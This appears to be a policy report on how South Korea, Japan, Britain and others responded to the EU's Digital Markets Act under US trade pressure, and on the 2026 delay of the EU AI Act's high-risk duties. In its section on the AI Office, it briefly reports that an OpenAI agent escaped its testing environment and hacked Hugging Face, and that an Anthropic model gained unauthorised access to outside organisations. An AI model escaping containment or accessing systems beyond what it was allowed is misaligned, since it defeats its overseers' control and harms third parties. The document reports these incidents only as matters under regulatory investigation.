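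The fairness bill would require platforms above a certain size to give the shops and restaurants that sell through them a written contract setting out commissions, the criteria for displaying products and the timing of payments. Platforms would also have to warn sellers before changing the terms, and pay them by a fixed deadline. The bill is closer to a milder 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with business users than to the DMA.

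Korea had already retreated from the DMA's method once. In December 2023, under the previous president, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) announced a law that would designate dominant platforms in advance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Korean platforms objected within weeks. In September 2024 the KFTC dropped advance designation and proposed to amend ordinary competition law instead, so that it would identify a dominant platform only after a suspected breach. Trump's tariffs and a European retreat cannot explain this change, because Joe Biden was still the US president and the EU had been applying the DMA's duties for only six months.

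Lee's election briefly revived the stricter version. In August 2025, Trump threatened countries with digital rules within hours of meeting Lee in the Oval Office, according to KEI's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. At his confirmation hearing in September, the KFTC's new chair, Joo Byung-gi, was unusually open about foreign pressure as a reason for holding back a law. He said that because of the trade negotiations "it is difficult to push the Monopoly Regulation Act aggressively", as reported by Sang-Young Park (2025) in *Korea-U.S. agreement effectively halts ‘the Online Platform Act’*.

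### A promise that names platform rules

The first version of the US–Korea trade deal, in July 2025, contained nothing on digital services. The version the two governments published that November, in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), committed both sides to ensuring that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in digital laws and policies, expressly including online platform regulations and network usage fees. USTR's *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade* contains the same commitment and also names both areas. Three months earlier, the EU had kept any mention of its platform law out of its own joint statement.

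The commitment covers both discrimination and unnecessary barriers, but Korea's defenders address only discrimination. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a Korean civic group, argued that the monopoly bill would not conflict with the trade talks because it would apply equally to the Korean companies Naver and Kakao. Washington could still consider a rule unnecessary even if it treats every company alike.

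Park expected the government to drop the monopoly bill and focus on the fairness bill. A Korean official told him that the fairness bill had little to do with trade, because it imposed only light obligations and covered all platforms. But on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, five business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked USTR to act against the fairness bill and bills on food delivery, citing the 2025 commitment. Two weeks later, CCIA (2026) called the fairness bill "inconsistent with the spirit" of the deal, which suggests that the deal's wording does not clearly rule the bill out.

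CCIA had published a brief against the fairness bill in September 2025, two months before the joint fact sheet, so this demand was not new, and Korea had not invited it by giving way on the monopoly bill. But the deal did give the American groups a Korean promise to cite.

By November 2026 both platform bills were still in committee, and the government was looking for an alternative. The Electronic Times (2026), a Korean technology newspaper, reported that the ruling party and the ministry for small businesses were considering an amendment to a law on cooperation between large and small companies. The amendment would let the ministry survey platforms' dealings with sellers, demand documents and publish an index of how well each platform treats its sellers. Platforms would have to share some transaction data with sellers. If the ministry found a breach of competition law, it could ask the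 KFTC to act.

The newspaper interprets the choice as an attempt to avoid trade friction by using a less conspicuous law. Domestic platforms still dislike it. Edaily (2026), a Korean business daily, reported that participants at a National Assembly meeting on 3 December warned of double regulation and a possible second Online Platform Act.

### Did the pressure on Korea stop?

The United States kept to the tariff rate it had promised but continued to press Korea over its digital rules. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise the tariff on Korean goods from 15% to 25%, citing the Korean parliament's delay in approving promised investments. The forced-labour tariffs of July were as high as 12.5% for Korea, according to The Korea Times' *US announces 12.5% tariffs on Korea, Japan over forced labor concerns* (2026). The November proposal would add at most 2.5 percentage points, keeping the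 total within the agreed ceiling of 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). None of these tariffs was based on platform rules.

The digital complaints grew during 2026. Many concerned Coupang, an online retailer that makes nearly all its sales in Korea but is listed in New York. Korean authorities began investigating the company after a data leak affected about 33 million users. In July, a House committee accused Korea of "discriminatory attacks" on Coupang and other American companies (The Korea Times, *House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang*, 2026). A White House official also called the investigations discriminatory (The Korea Times, *Korea, US share need to 'stably' manage Coupang issue*, 2026). Also in July, the State Department expressed "significant concerns"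 about a Korean law on false information online (Park Ji-won, *US State Department expresses 'significant concerns' over Korea's 'fake news' law*, 2026). USTR's file on a Section 301 petition over Coupang includes the joint fact sheet as an exhibit.

Korea made other concessions in the meantime. CCIA praised the country for moving to allow exports of detailed map data, which Google had wanted for years, and for introducing attorney–client privilege in investigations. In the same statement, CCIA listed further changes it wanted, including access to government cloud contracts and an end to "discriminatory competition enforcement practices".

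Korea held back a new law but continued to defend its policies and enforce existing law. In July its trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, spent four days in Washington telling ten members of Congress and companies including Google and Apple that Korean digital policy did not discriminate, according to iNews24 (2026). In November the KFTC announced provisional fines on Coupang, which Washington was defending, and on Woowa Brothers, operator of the delivery app Baemin, for abusing their dominance of food delivery and other violations. Korea Pro's *KFTC fines against Baemin and Coupang expose Seoul’s platform policy dilemma* (2026) puts the fines at 300.8 billion won for Coupang and 331.1 billion for Woowa, about $468 million in total.

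The non-American company received the larger fine, which supports Joo's argument that the KFTC applies the same standard to everyone. The longer record gives his argument less support. From 2016 to 2025, the average financial penalty on American companies was 21 times the average for Korean companies, according to the ITIF report *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026). Abuse-of-dominance cases account for 87% of the total for American companies, and without them the ratio falls to 3.

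Most of the gap therefore comes from one type of case, in which the companies are large by definition. A fine of about 1 trillion won on the chip designer Qualcomm, which Korea's Supreme Court upheld in 2023, probably accounts for much of the gap. American companies big enough to attract an investigation in Korea also tend to be far bigger than the average Korean company in the sample. A threefold gap is still worth explaining, but an average that doesn't adjust for sales cannot show whether bias is the cause.

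Korean experts do not expect the pressure to end with Trump. Heo Yoon of Sogang University told News1 that both American parties are sensitive about platform laws, partly because they fear that Chinese platforms would gain whatever American ones lost. In July a Republican and a Democrat proposed an amendment requiring the commerce secretary to report to Congress on whether Korean policy favours Chinese competitors, but it never reached the House floor. If Heo is right, Korea will need a reputation for standing firm long after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

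### Japan and Britain went ahead

Japan passed a law on smartphone software in June 2024 that took full effect on 18 December 2025. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and the Japanese competition authority has designated only Apple, its Japanese subsidiary and Google. Officials argued that the two companies controlled the market and that ordinary antitrust cases took too long. They had studied the DMA, but the Japanese law gives companies more room than the DMA does to refuse a rival access for reasons of security, privacy or child protection. When the law took effect, Apple opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores, as it had done in Europe.

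Japan enforces a platform competition law that binds two American companies and no Japanese-owned ones, while Korea shelved a bill that would also have covered Korean platforms. Yet both countries faced forced-labour tariffs in July 2026 and received the same 15% ceiling in the November proposal, so shelving the bill brought Korea no visible advantage in its general tariff rate. Japan, however, had promised larger investments and had passed its law before Trump returned to office. Washington may have concentrated on Korea because stopping a bill is easier than getting a parliament to repeal a statute.

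The United Kingdom passed its law in May 2024 and brought the digital part into force in January 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give "strategic market status" to a company with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and then write rules for that company. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The official reason for the regime was that conventional competition cases were too slow for digital markets.

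Since then the British government has pushed the CMA to be gentler. In January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business and told the authority to give more weight to economic growth. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had promised in October 2024, before Trump won the election, to make regulators take growth seriously, so American pressure may not explain the change, even though the chair left the day after Trump's inauguration. In February 2026 the CMA proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on how they review and rank apps, instead of imposing formal requirements at once. The government's growth policy could explain that decision, but so could worry about American tariffs.

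### Brazil, India and Australia

Brazil's first bill on the EU model would have given the telecoms regulator new powers over platforms. Brazil scrapped it after widespread criticism, according to *The DMA's Brussels Effect Tested And Contested* (Cseres, 2025). Its replacement, Bill 4675/2025, draws on German, British and Japanese law and gives the powers to the competition authority.

American pressure did not stop Brazil from proposing a platform law. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing attacks on American digital companies among other grievances, and USTR opened a Section 301 investigation that covered digital trade. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent the new bill to Congress that September. Brazil was less exposed than Korea, since it sends about 12% of its goods exports to the United States, against nearly 19% for Korea, and has no American garrison.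 Defying Trump was also popular with Brazilian voters. The industry apparently still cares about the bill's fate, because CCIA published a Portuguese version of its November 2026 press release against the DMA.

India published a draft Digital Competition Bill in March 2024. It closely followed the DMA and would have imposed duties in advance on companies above certain size and user thresholds. An American business group asked the government in May to reconsider the draft, and some Indian start-ups feared that the thresholds would catch them as they grew. In 2025 the corporate affairs ministry chose to commission a market study before deciding which companies the law should cover, and it had not introduced a bill by the end of that year. In their February 2026 trade deal, India and the United States agreed to address "discriminatory or burdensome" practices in digital trade. Washington could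 cite this wording against the bill if it returns, but the agreement came after the delay.

Australia's Treasury proposed a platform competition regime in December 2024, starting with app stores and advertising technology. A year later, the government had neither introduced a bill nor dropped the plan. Australia is a fairly good test of whether American trade pressure explains such delays, because the United States buys only about 5% of its goods exports. Its hesitation could suggest that tariffs were not the main obstacle. But Australia relies on the United States for its defence and plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from it, so it is still open to American influence.

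| Country | Main decision | Reason officials gave | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Held back the monopoly bill, September 2025 | Trade negotiations with the US | Both bills in committee; milder substitute under discussion, December 2026 |
| Japan | Passed a smartphone law, June 2024 | Two companies control the market; ordinary cases are slow | In full effect since December 2025 |
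| United Kingdom | Passed a law, May 2024 | Ordinary cases are slow; later, a need for growth | In force; three designations in October 2025 |
| Brazil | Sent a new bill to Congress, September 2025 | Competition in digital markets | Bill before Congress at the end of 2025 |
| India | Delayed its draft bill, 2025 | More evidence needed on which companies to cover | No bill in parliament at the end of 2025 |
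| Australia | Proposed a regime, December 2024 | Better protection for competition and consumers | No bill at the end of 2025 |

### American pressure or European retreat?

Only Korean officials cited American pressure as their reason for slowing down, and no official in the table cited a European retreat. These statements are imperfect evidence, because a Korean minister may find it convenient to blame Washington for shelving a bill that Korean companies also opposed, and an Indian minister would rather not admit giving in to anyone.

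The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, too late to have caused Korea's decision to hold back its monopoly bill, India's delay or Brazil's change of model. Korea held back its bill in the same month that the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion after hesitating for four days, so Korean officials were watching a European regulator that did act. Park's article contrasts Korea with the EU, where it describes platform regulation as getting stricter. Cseres reports that commentators pronounced the Brussels effect dead in the week of the proposal, and she asks how countries that had copied EU laws should now proceed. That question may affect those countries' later choices.

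American pressure on the EU's imitators also did not depend on what the EU did, since USTR could threaten Korea whether or not the Commission fined Apple. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the competition scholar Aurelien Portuese suggested changing US trade law to make it easier to act against any jurisdiction that adopts discriminatory rules like the DMA's. If Congress did so, new platform laws would probably become rarer even if the EU fully enforced the DMA.

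CCIA offers a third explanation, that the DMA's results did not impress other governments. Its *Study Finds EU Digital Markets Act Has Failed to Deliver Promised Benefits* (2026) summarises a CCIA-funded study of ten jurisdictions, which concludes that delayed products and higher costs for small businesses in Europe discouraged other governments from copying the law. This is plausible, and some of the evidence comes from outside the industry. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* reports that Google still has 87% of the European search market and that Brussels itself is beginning to doubt whether the DMA has stimulated competition. But CCIA also lobbies Washington to act against these laws, and its explanation leaves out the effect of that lobbying, which is hard to defend in Korea's case after what Joo said.

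The public record is not enough to separate the explanations for India, Australia and Britain. All three governments had domestic reasons for caution, had reason to fear Washington, and could see that the DMA's benefits were uncertain. American pressure and the EU's example might also work together. While the EU is enforcing the DMA, the United States has to divide its attention between the EU and the governments that copy the law. If the EU stopped, the remaining imitators would be easier to single out. Korea's experience shows that European enforcement did not protect the country enough from American pressure in 2025, but it cannot show how Korea would have behaved if the EU had given in.

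### When a narrower law is a retreat

CCIA's figure of 11 combines governments that gave up with governments that passed something narrower, and CCIA presents both as evidence against the DMA. Britain fits neither group well. An expert panel proposed the idea of strategic market status in March 2019, 21 months before the Commission proposed the DMA. The British regime is a more flexible rival design, and its flexibility cannot be a concession to threats Trump made six years later.

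Several of the other differences also have ordinary explanations. Jiravuttipong (2026), in *The Global Race to Rein in Big Tech*, finds that regulators have adapted digital competition rules to their own political and economic realities. Cseres argues that copied laws rarely become established if they ignore local institutions. On her account, Brazil's second bill may last longer than a faithful copy of the DMA would have, because it builds on an existing competition authority.

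Some changes also make a law easier to defend against Washington. Japan's exceptions for security address one of Apple's main complaints about the DMA. A rule written for one company after an investigation, as in Britain, is harder to call arbitrary than a list of duties that applies automatically. Negotiated commitments give the company a say in the outcome and less to appeal against, but they are easier to break. If Apple or Google breaks its promises on app review, the CMA's main recourse is to impose the formal requirements it had held back, so the company loses time but may pay no fine.

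Whether a law still bans in advance the conduct that worried the regulator is a more useful test than how broad the law is. Japan's law passes this test because it requires Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones there. Korea's substitute bill would not ban a platform from ranking its own products first. The platform would get a poor score in a published index, and the KFTC would still have to prove an abuse afterwards under ordinary law. The KFTC fined Coupang for such rankings in 2024, but each case takes years and settles the matter for only one company.

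## The delay of the EU AI Act and its causes

The Commission held back its DMA fines for days or months, whereas the EU openly amended the AI Act to postpone its central part by 16 months. The best-documented reason for the delay is that technical standards were late, but European companies and governments also wanted more time for reasons of their own. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but the parts of the Act that American AI companies and the US government had complained about most took effect on schedule.

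### What changed and what stayed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved some dates and left others alone.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
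| The same marking, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the delay amounts to an exemption. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that was on the market before they take effect, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The original Act had the same exemption, but the cut-off has moved with the deadline to December 2027. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design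 alone afterwards. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last many years, but some products launched during the 16-month delay will remain exempt well after it ends.

Parliament and the national governments weakened the AI Act less than the Commission had proposed. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, the Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and to end the registration requirement for systems that providers judge low-risk. Under the final law, companies must support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it, and providers must still register these systems, but on a shorter form.

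The legislators went further than the Commission by moving machinery, such as industrial robots, out of the AI Act's direct scope. They told the Commission to write matching safety requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The Commission can also limit the Act's duties for other products where existing safety law gives equal protection.

The same law, though meant to lighten the rules, also added a ban. The Act now prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the newest is AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission had opened a DSA investigation into X after sexualised images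 made with its AI tool Grok spread on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban gave the EU a new power over products like Grok during a trade dispute.

The law also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office alone now oversees AI systems built on such a model if the same company or group makes both, as well as AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee AI in some fields, including policing, border control and finance. Taylor Wessing sees this as a lesson from the GDPR's one-stop-shop.

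### How the AI Office has used its powers

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

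Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

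Two incidents that summer gave the office its first hard cases. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing.

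The Commission's statements have been tougher than its actions. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A request for information is the mildest of the formal powers, and no fine or recall had followed by early December. The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

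So the Commission did not wait for better relations with Washington before questioning American AI companies. In the DMA cases, however, the effect of trade pressure appeared when the Commission had to announce a decision, and no AI case has reached that stage. Most large developers have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months will decide whether companies treat the code as a serious commitment or a gesture.

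### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. It wanted the high-risk duties to start only after it had confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready. Companies would then have had six months to comply for listed uses and 12 months for products. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have started on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

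Parliament replaced this with fixed dates and added the nudifier ban. It adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal early on 7 May. On 16 June Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The Council, which needed only a qualified majority of governments, approved it on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline, and took effect on 27 July.

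Support in Parliament fell from 89% of votes cast in March to 65% in June. Opposition hardly grew, so most of the lost support became abstentions. These members would not endorse the result, but they also would not risk the old deadline taking effect.

The drawback of the fixed dates is that the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready in time. But the fixed dates also remove a decision that the Commission would have had to make alone, and that a foreign government could have pressed it to delay.

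### Late standards, guidance and authorities

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards turn these into specific procedures and tests. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that date, and in June 2025 the Commission amended the request, as Perugini notes.

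The EU cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That was 18 months after the original due date and more than two months after most duties for high-risk AI systems would have started. Quality management is one of ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards.

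Governments and the Commission were late too. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Many missed the deadline, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents independent testing companies. In Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Taidi says that without those authorities, nobody could approve the companies that are supposed to check AI systems. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

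The lack of finished standards is the strongest explanation for the delay. The problem was visible before the Commission proposed the delay, the standards timetable dates from before Trump's return to office, and the proposal tied the new start date to the missing standards. The final law also cites delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up authorities, though legislators would presumably have given the same reasons if they had yielded to pressure.

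But companies could have met the old deadline. The standards are voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards are late. The shortage of approved testing companies explains the delay even less, because among the listed uses only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Makers of hiring and credit-scoring tools assess their own systems, yet they got 16 extra months, while makers of products, many of whom do need an assessor, got 12. Without standards, complying on time would have been expensive and legally uncertain, and many companies would have had to redo the work later.

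The delay was also somewhat connected to lobbying, since companies help write the standards. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the joint committee drafting them came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November 2026 to make the process more open. But there is no evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose, and agreeing on how to measure bias or robustness is hard enough to explain a long delay.

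### European companies and governments

European businesses complained about the Act long before Trump's return. In June 2023, while legislators were still negotiating it, more than 150 executives from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Renault warned in an open letter that it would harm Europe's competitiveness. In a September 2024 report on competitiveness requested by the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, criticised the number and complexity of the EU's technology laws. That November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". They met three days after Trump's election, but the draft of their statement and the Draghi report were both written before it.

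Calls for a delay became explicit in 2025. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The next day Regnier, speaking for the Commission, replied that "there is no stop the clock" and no grace period. In September Draghi said the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay.

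The final law also looks like something European industry would want. Machinery makers, which are especially important in Germany and Italy, got their own rules. Small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the EU's definition of a small business, got lighter treatment. European banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

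However, industry did not get the pause it wanted in July 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models, which took effect a month later. The 2023 complaints had not stopped legislators from passing the Act either. Lobbying alone therefore does not explain why the Commission changed its mind between July and November 2025. By then the standards were months overdue, and France and Germany were ready to support a delay. The EU also struck its trade deal with Trump in those months, so the timing fits more than one explanation.

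### American companies

American companies had their own complaints, mostly about general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied EU officials not to treat such models as high-risk by default, according to a 2023 report in Time magazine. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice for these models.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Commission was proposing the delay after pushback from large technology companies. Armangau reports that CCIA welcomed the delay but complained that the proposal "misses critical opportunities". CCIA wanted a higher threshold for "systemic risk", the category of models with the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. CCIA also objected to how the Act's copyright rules apply outside Europe, but the final law made neither of the changes it wanted.

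American companies still gained from the delay, because several of them sell hiring software and other high-risk systems in Europe. European banks, insurers and manufacturers benefit as well, so BEUC, the European consumer organisation, overstated the case when it called the Commission's proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Because American and European companies both wanted more time, the delay of the high-risk duties does not show whose lobbying worked.

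### The US government

The US government's objections also predate Trump's second term. In October 2022 the Biden administration sent European governments an unofficial paper asking for a narrower definition of AI and more lenient treatment of general-purpose systems, according to Euractiv. The objections became more forceful and more public in 2025. In Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. On the same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement. The speech probably did not prompt the withdrawal, because the Commission had already prepared the annual work programme that included it.

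In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice in a letter to the Commission, Bloomberg reported. The Commission published the code in July, and the duties it covers applied from August. The EU therefore changed neither the law nor the timetable for the part of the AI Act that Washington had singled out.

The best evidence of American influence on the delay itself is a Financial Times report of 7 November 2025, based on a leaked draft of the proposal. It described heavy pressure from technology companies and the US government, and a senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the AI Act and other digital rules. This shows that the two sides discussed the changes, but not that Washington asked for the high-risk delay or that the Commission granted it in return for anything.

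The new dates, December 2027 and August 2028, also both come before Trump's term ends, which fits poorly with the idea that Europe was waiting for him to leave. If the Commission had mainly wanted to avoid a confrontation with his administration, it could have proposed a longer delay.

It is more plausible that American pressure influenced the delay than that it caused it. Perugini argues that the pressure had support within the Commission and the member states. An official who already thought the deadline unrealistic would have found it easier to say so when a delay might also please Washington. Pressure of this kind leaves little evidence, and it could have affected the length of the delay.

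### Which cause fits best?

The four causes predict different choices about what to delay.

| Cause | What it should affect | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| Late standards, guidance and authorities | The high-risk duties, until the standards are ready | Delayed them; the proposal tied the start to the standards, but the final law fixed the dates |
| European companies and governments | The high-risk duties, with extra relief for manufacturers and smaller companies | Delayed them, gave machinery its own regime and helped small mid-caps |
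| US companies | The duties on general-purpose models, the copyright rules and the AI Office's powers | Kept the duties and their dates, and widened the AI Office's powers |
| US government | The same duties, along with the DMA and DSA | Kept them, and amended neither platform law |

The first two explanations fit what happened much better than the other two. The duties on general-purpose models already applied when the Commission made its proposal, which complicates the comparison, because legislators find it harder to suspend a duty in force than to postpone a future one. But the AI Office's enforcement powers were still nine months away. The EU could have postponed those powers in the same law, which would have helped the large American developers more than anything else in the package, but it kept the date.

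Postponing the marking duty helped makers of generative AI, many of them American, more directly than any other part of the delay. The leaked draft would have given existing systems an extra year, according to the Financial Times. The Commission proposed six months, and the final law allows four. The EU thus became stricter on this point while American threats over its digital rules continued.

The EU would therefore probably have delayed the high-risk duties even without American pressure. It is less certain that the delay would have been 16 months, since France and Germany had asked for 12 and the late standards could justify either length.

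### Does the delay protect the law's credibility?

Supporters of the delay argue that a deadline few companies can meet discredits a law more than postponing it does. Taylor Wessing observes that "it's hard to comply when you don't know what compliance looks like". If the duties had started in August 2026, many companies would have been in breach, and several countries would have had no authority in place to enforce them. The German evidence on the GDPR suggests that companies neglect duties that nobody can check. By August 2027, companies might have become used to ignoring the law, which is harder to repair than a delay.

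Critics reply that companies also learn from the EU's behavior. In July 2025 the Commission ruled out a pause, but it proposed one less than five months later. Companies that had waited and lobbied did better than those that had trusted the Commission and paid early for work they could have postponed.

This could affect the next deadline. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company that puts off its preparations spends an extra €300,000 rushing if the deadline holds, but saves €200,000 if it moves. Waiting then saves money on average if the chance of a delay is more than 60%. A first delay can raise many companies' estimates above that level. Their lack of preparation then becomes an argument for moving the deadline again, even if the standards are ready.

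The delay also leaves people affected by high-risk systems with less protection. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased AI model could deny somebody a loan without that person knowing. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require lenders to test their models for bias or document the results.

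Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side, arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, a real reform would have changed the requirements, but the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and Brussels only gained time. This criticism underrates the exemption for machinery, but it is right about most listed uses, for which a company will have to do nearly the same things in December 2027 as it would have done in August 2026.

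Whether the delay was a mistake depends on what was wrong with the old deadline. If the main problem was missing standards, the EU needed the extra time. If the requirements themselves are too heavy, the same companies will make the same complaints in 2027 and can cite this delay as a precedent. Both may be true. A finished standard makes a requirement clearer, but a small company can also learn from it for the first time how much work the requirement involves.

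The damage to credibility has been moderate so far. The delay had a real domestic cause that outsiders could check, so it should change beliefs about the EU's resolve much less than a retreat under threat would. The Commission's flat denial in July 2025 that there would be a delay did more avoidable harm. If it had said then that the date depended on the standards, which was true, its later proposal to delay would have looked like a plan instead of a reversal.

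### What a second delay would show

The legislators tried to make another postponement harder to justify. Under the new law, the Commission should have the standards and guidance in place in good time "to avoid further delays". The law also sets deadlines in 2027 for some of the guidance. These promises do not prevent a future legislature from changing the dates again.

The standards could still be late. When the EU cited the first one in October 2026, companies had about 13 months before the duties on listed uses begin and 21 before those on products. Perugini cites an estimate that certification takes nine to 24 months. A manufacturer that needs an outside assessor and gets the last standard it needs in late 2027 could miss the August 2028 deadline through no fault of its own.

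The first delay took eight months from proposal to law, so the Commission would have to propose another by about April 2027 to be sure of postponing the December 2027 deadline. If it hasn't done so by then, companies will have a good reason to take the deadline seriously.

If important standards were still missing and the EU postponed only the duties that rely on them, a second delay would mainly show that the EU writes laws faster than it can prepare for them. That would weaken confidence in its competence more than in its resolve. If the standards were ready and the EU delayed anyway, a lack of domestic preparation could no longer explain the delay. In the earlier worked example, which uses invented numbers, a first excusable delay lowers the belief that a regulator is firm from 0.60 to 0.53. A second excusable delay would lower it only to 0.46, but a delay that observers read as yielding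 to a threat would lower it to about 0.14.

If the EU suspended the duties on general-purpose models or the AI Office's power to fine their developers, especially while a tariff threat was pending, the American explanation would become much stronger. The same would be true if the AI Office stopped pursuing its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic without publishing a reason, although outsiders might not notice for a long time.

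## What companies and other governments did after the AI Act delay

Some companies slowed their preparations after the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties. The delay has had little visible effect on other governments so far. South Korea and Vietnam brought AI laws with European features into force in early 2026. Canada and the United Kingdom had shelved their plans well before the proposal. Australia dropped a plan for binding rules 13 days after the proposal, but an official advisory body had already recommended a pause in August.

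### When early preparation pays

Suppose, in invented units, that a company pays 10 to prepare early for a rule, and wastes that money if the rule never applies. If the rule applies on time and the company is not ready, rushed changes, lost sales and possible fines cost it 25. If *p* is the chance that the rule applies on time, waiting costs 25*p* on average, so preparing is cheaper when *p* is above 0.4.

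| Chance that the rule applies on time | Average cost of waiting | Cost of preparing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | Prepare |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 10 | Prepare |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 10 | Wait |

If a first delay lowers the company's estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, the company still prepares, though its gain from preparing falls from 10 to 2.5. If a second delay lowers the estimate to 0.3, the company stops preparing. A regulator could therefore see no reaction to its first delay, conclude that delays are harmless, and cause the company to stop preparing by delaying again.

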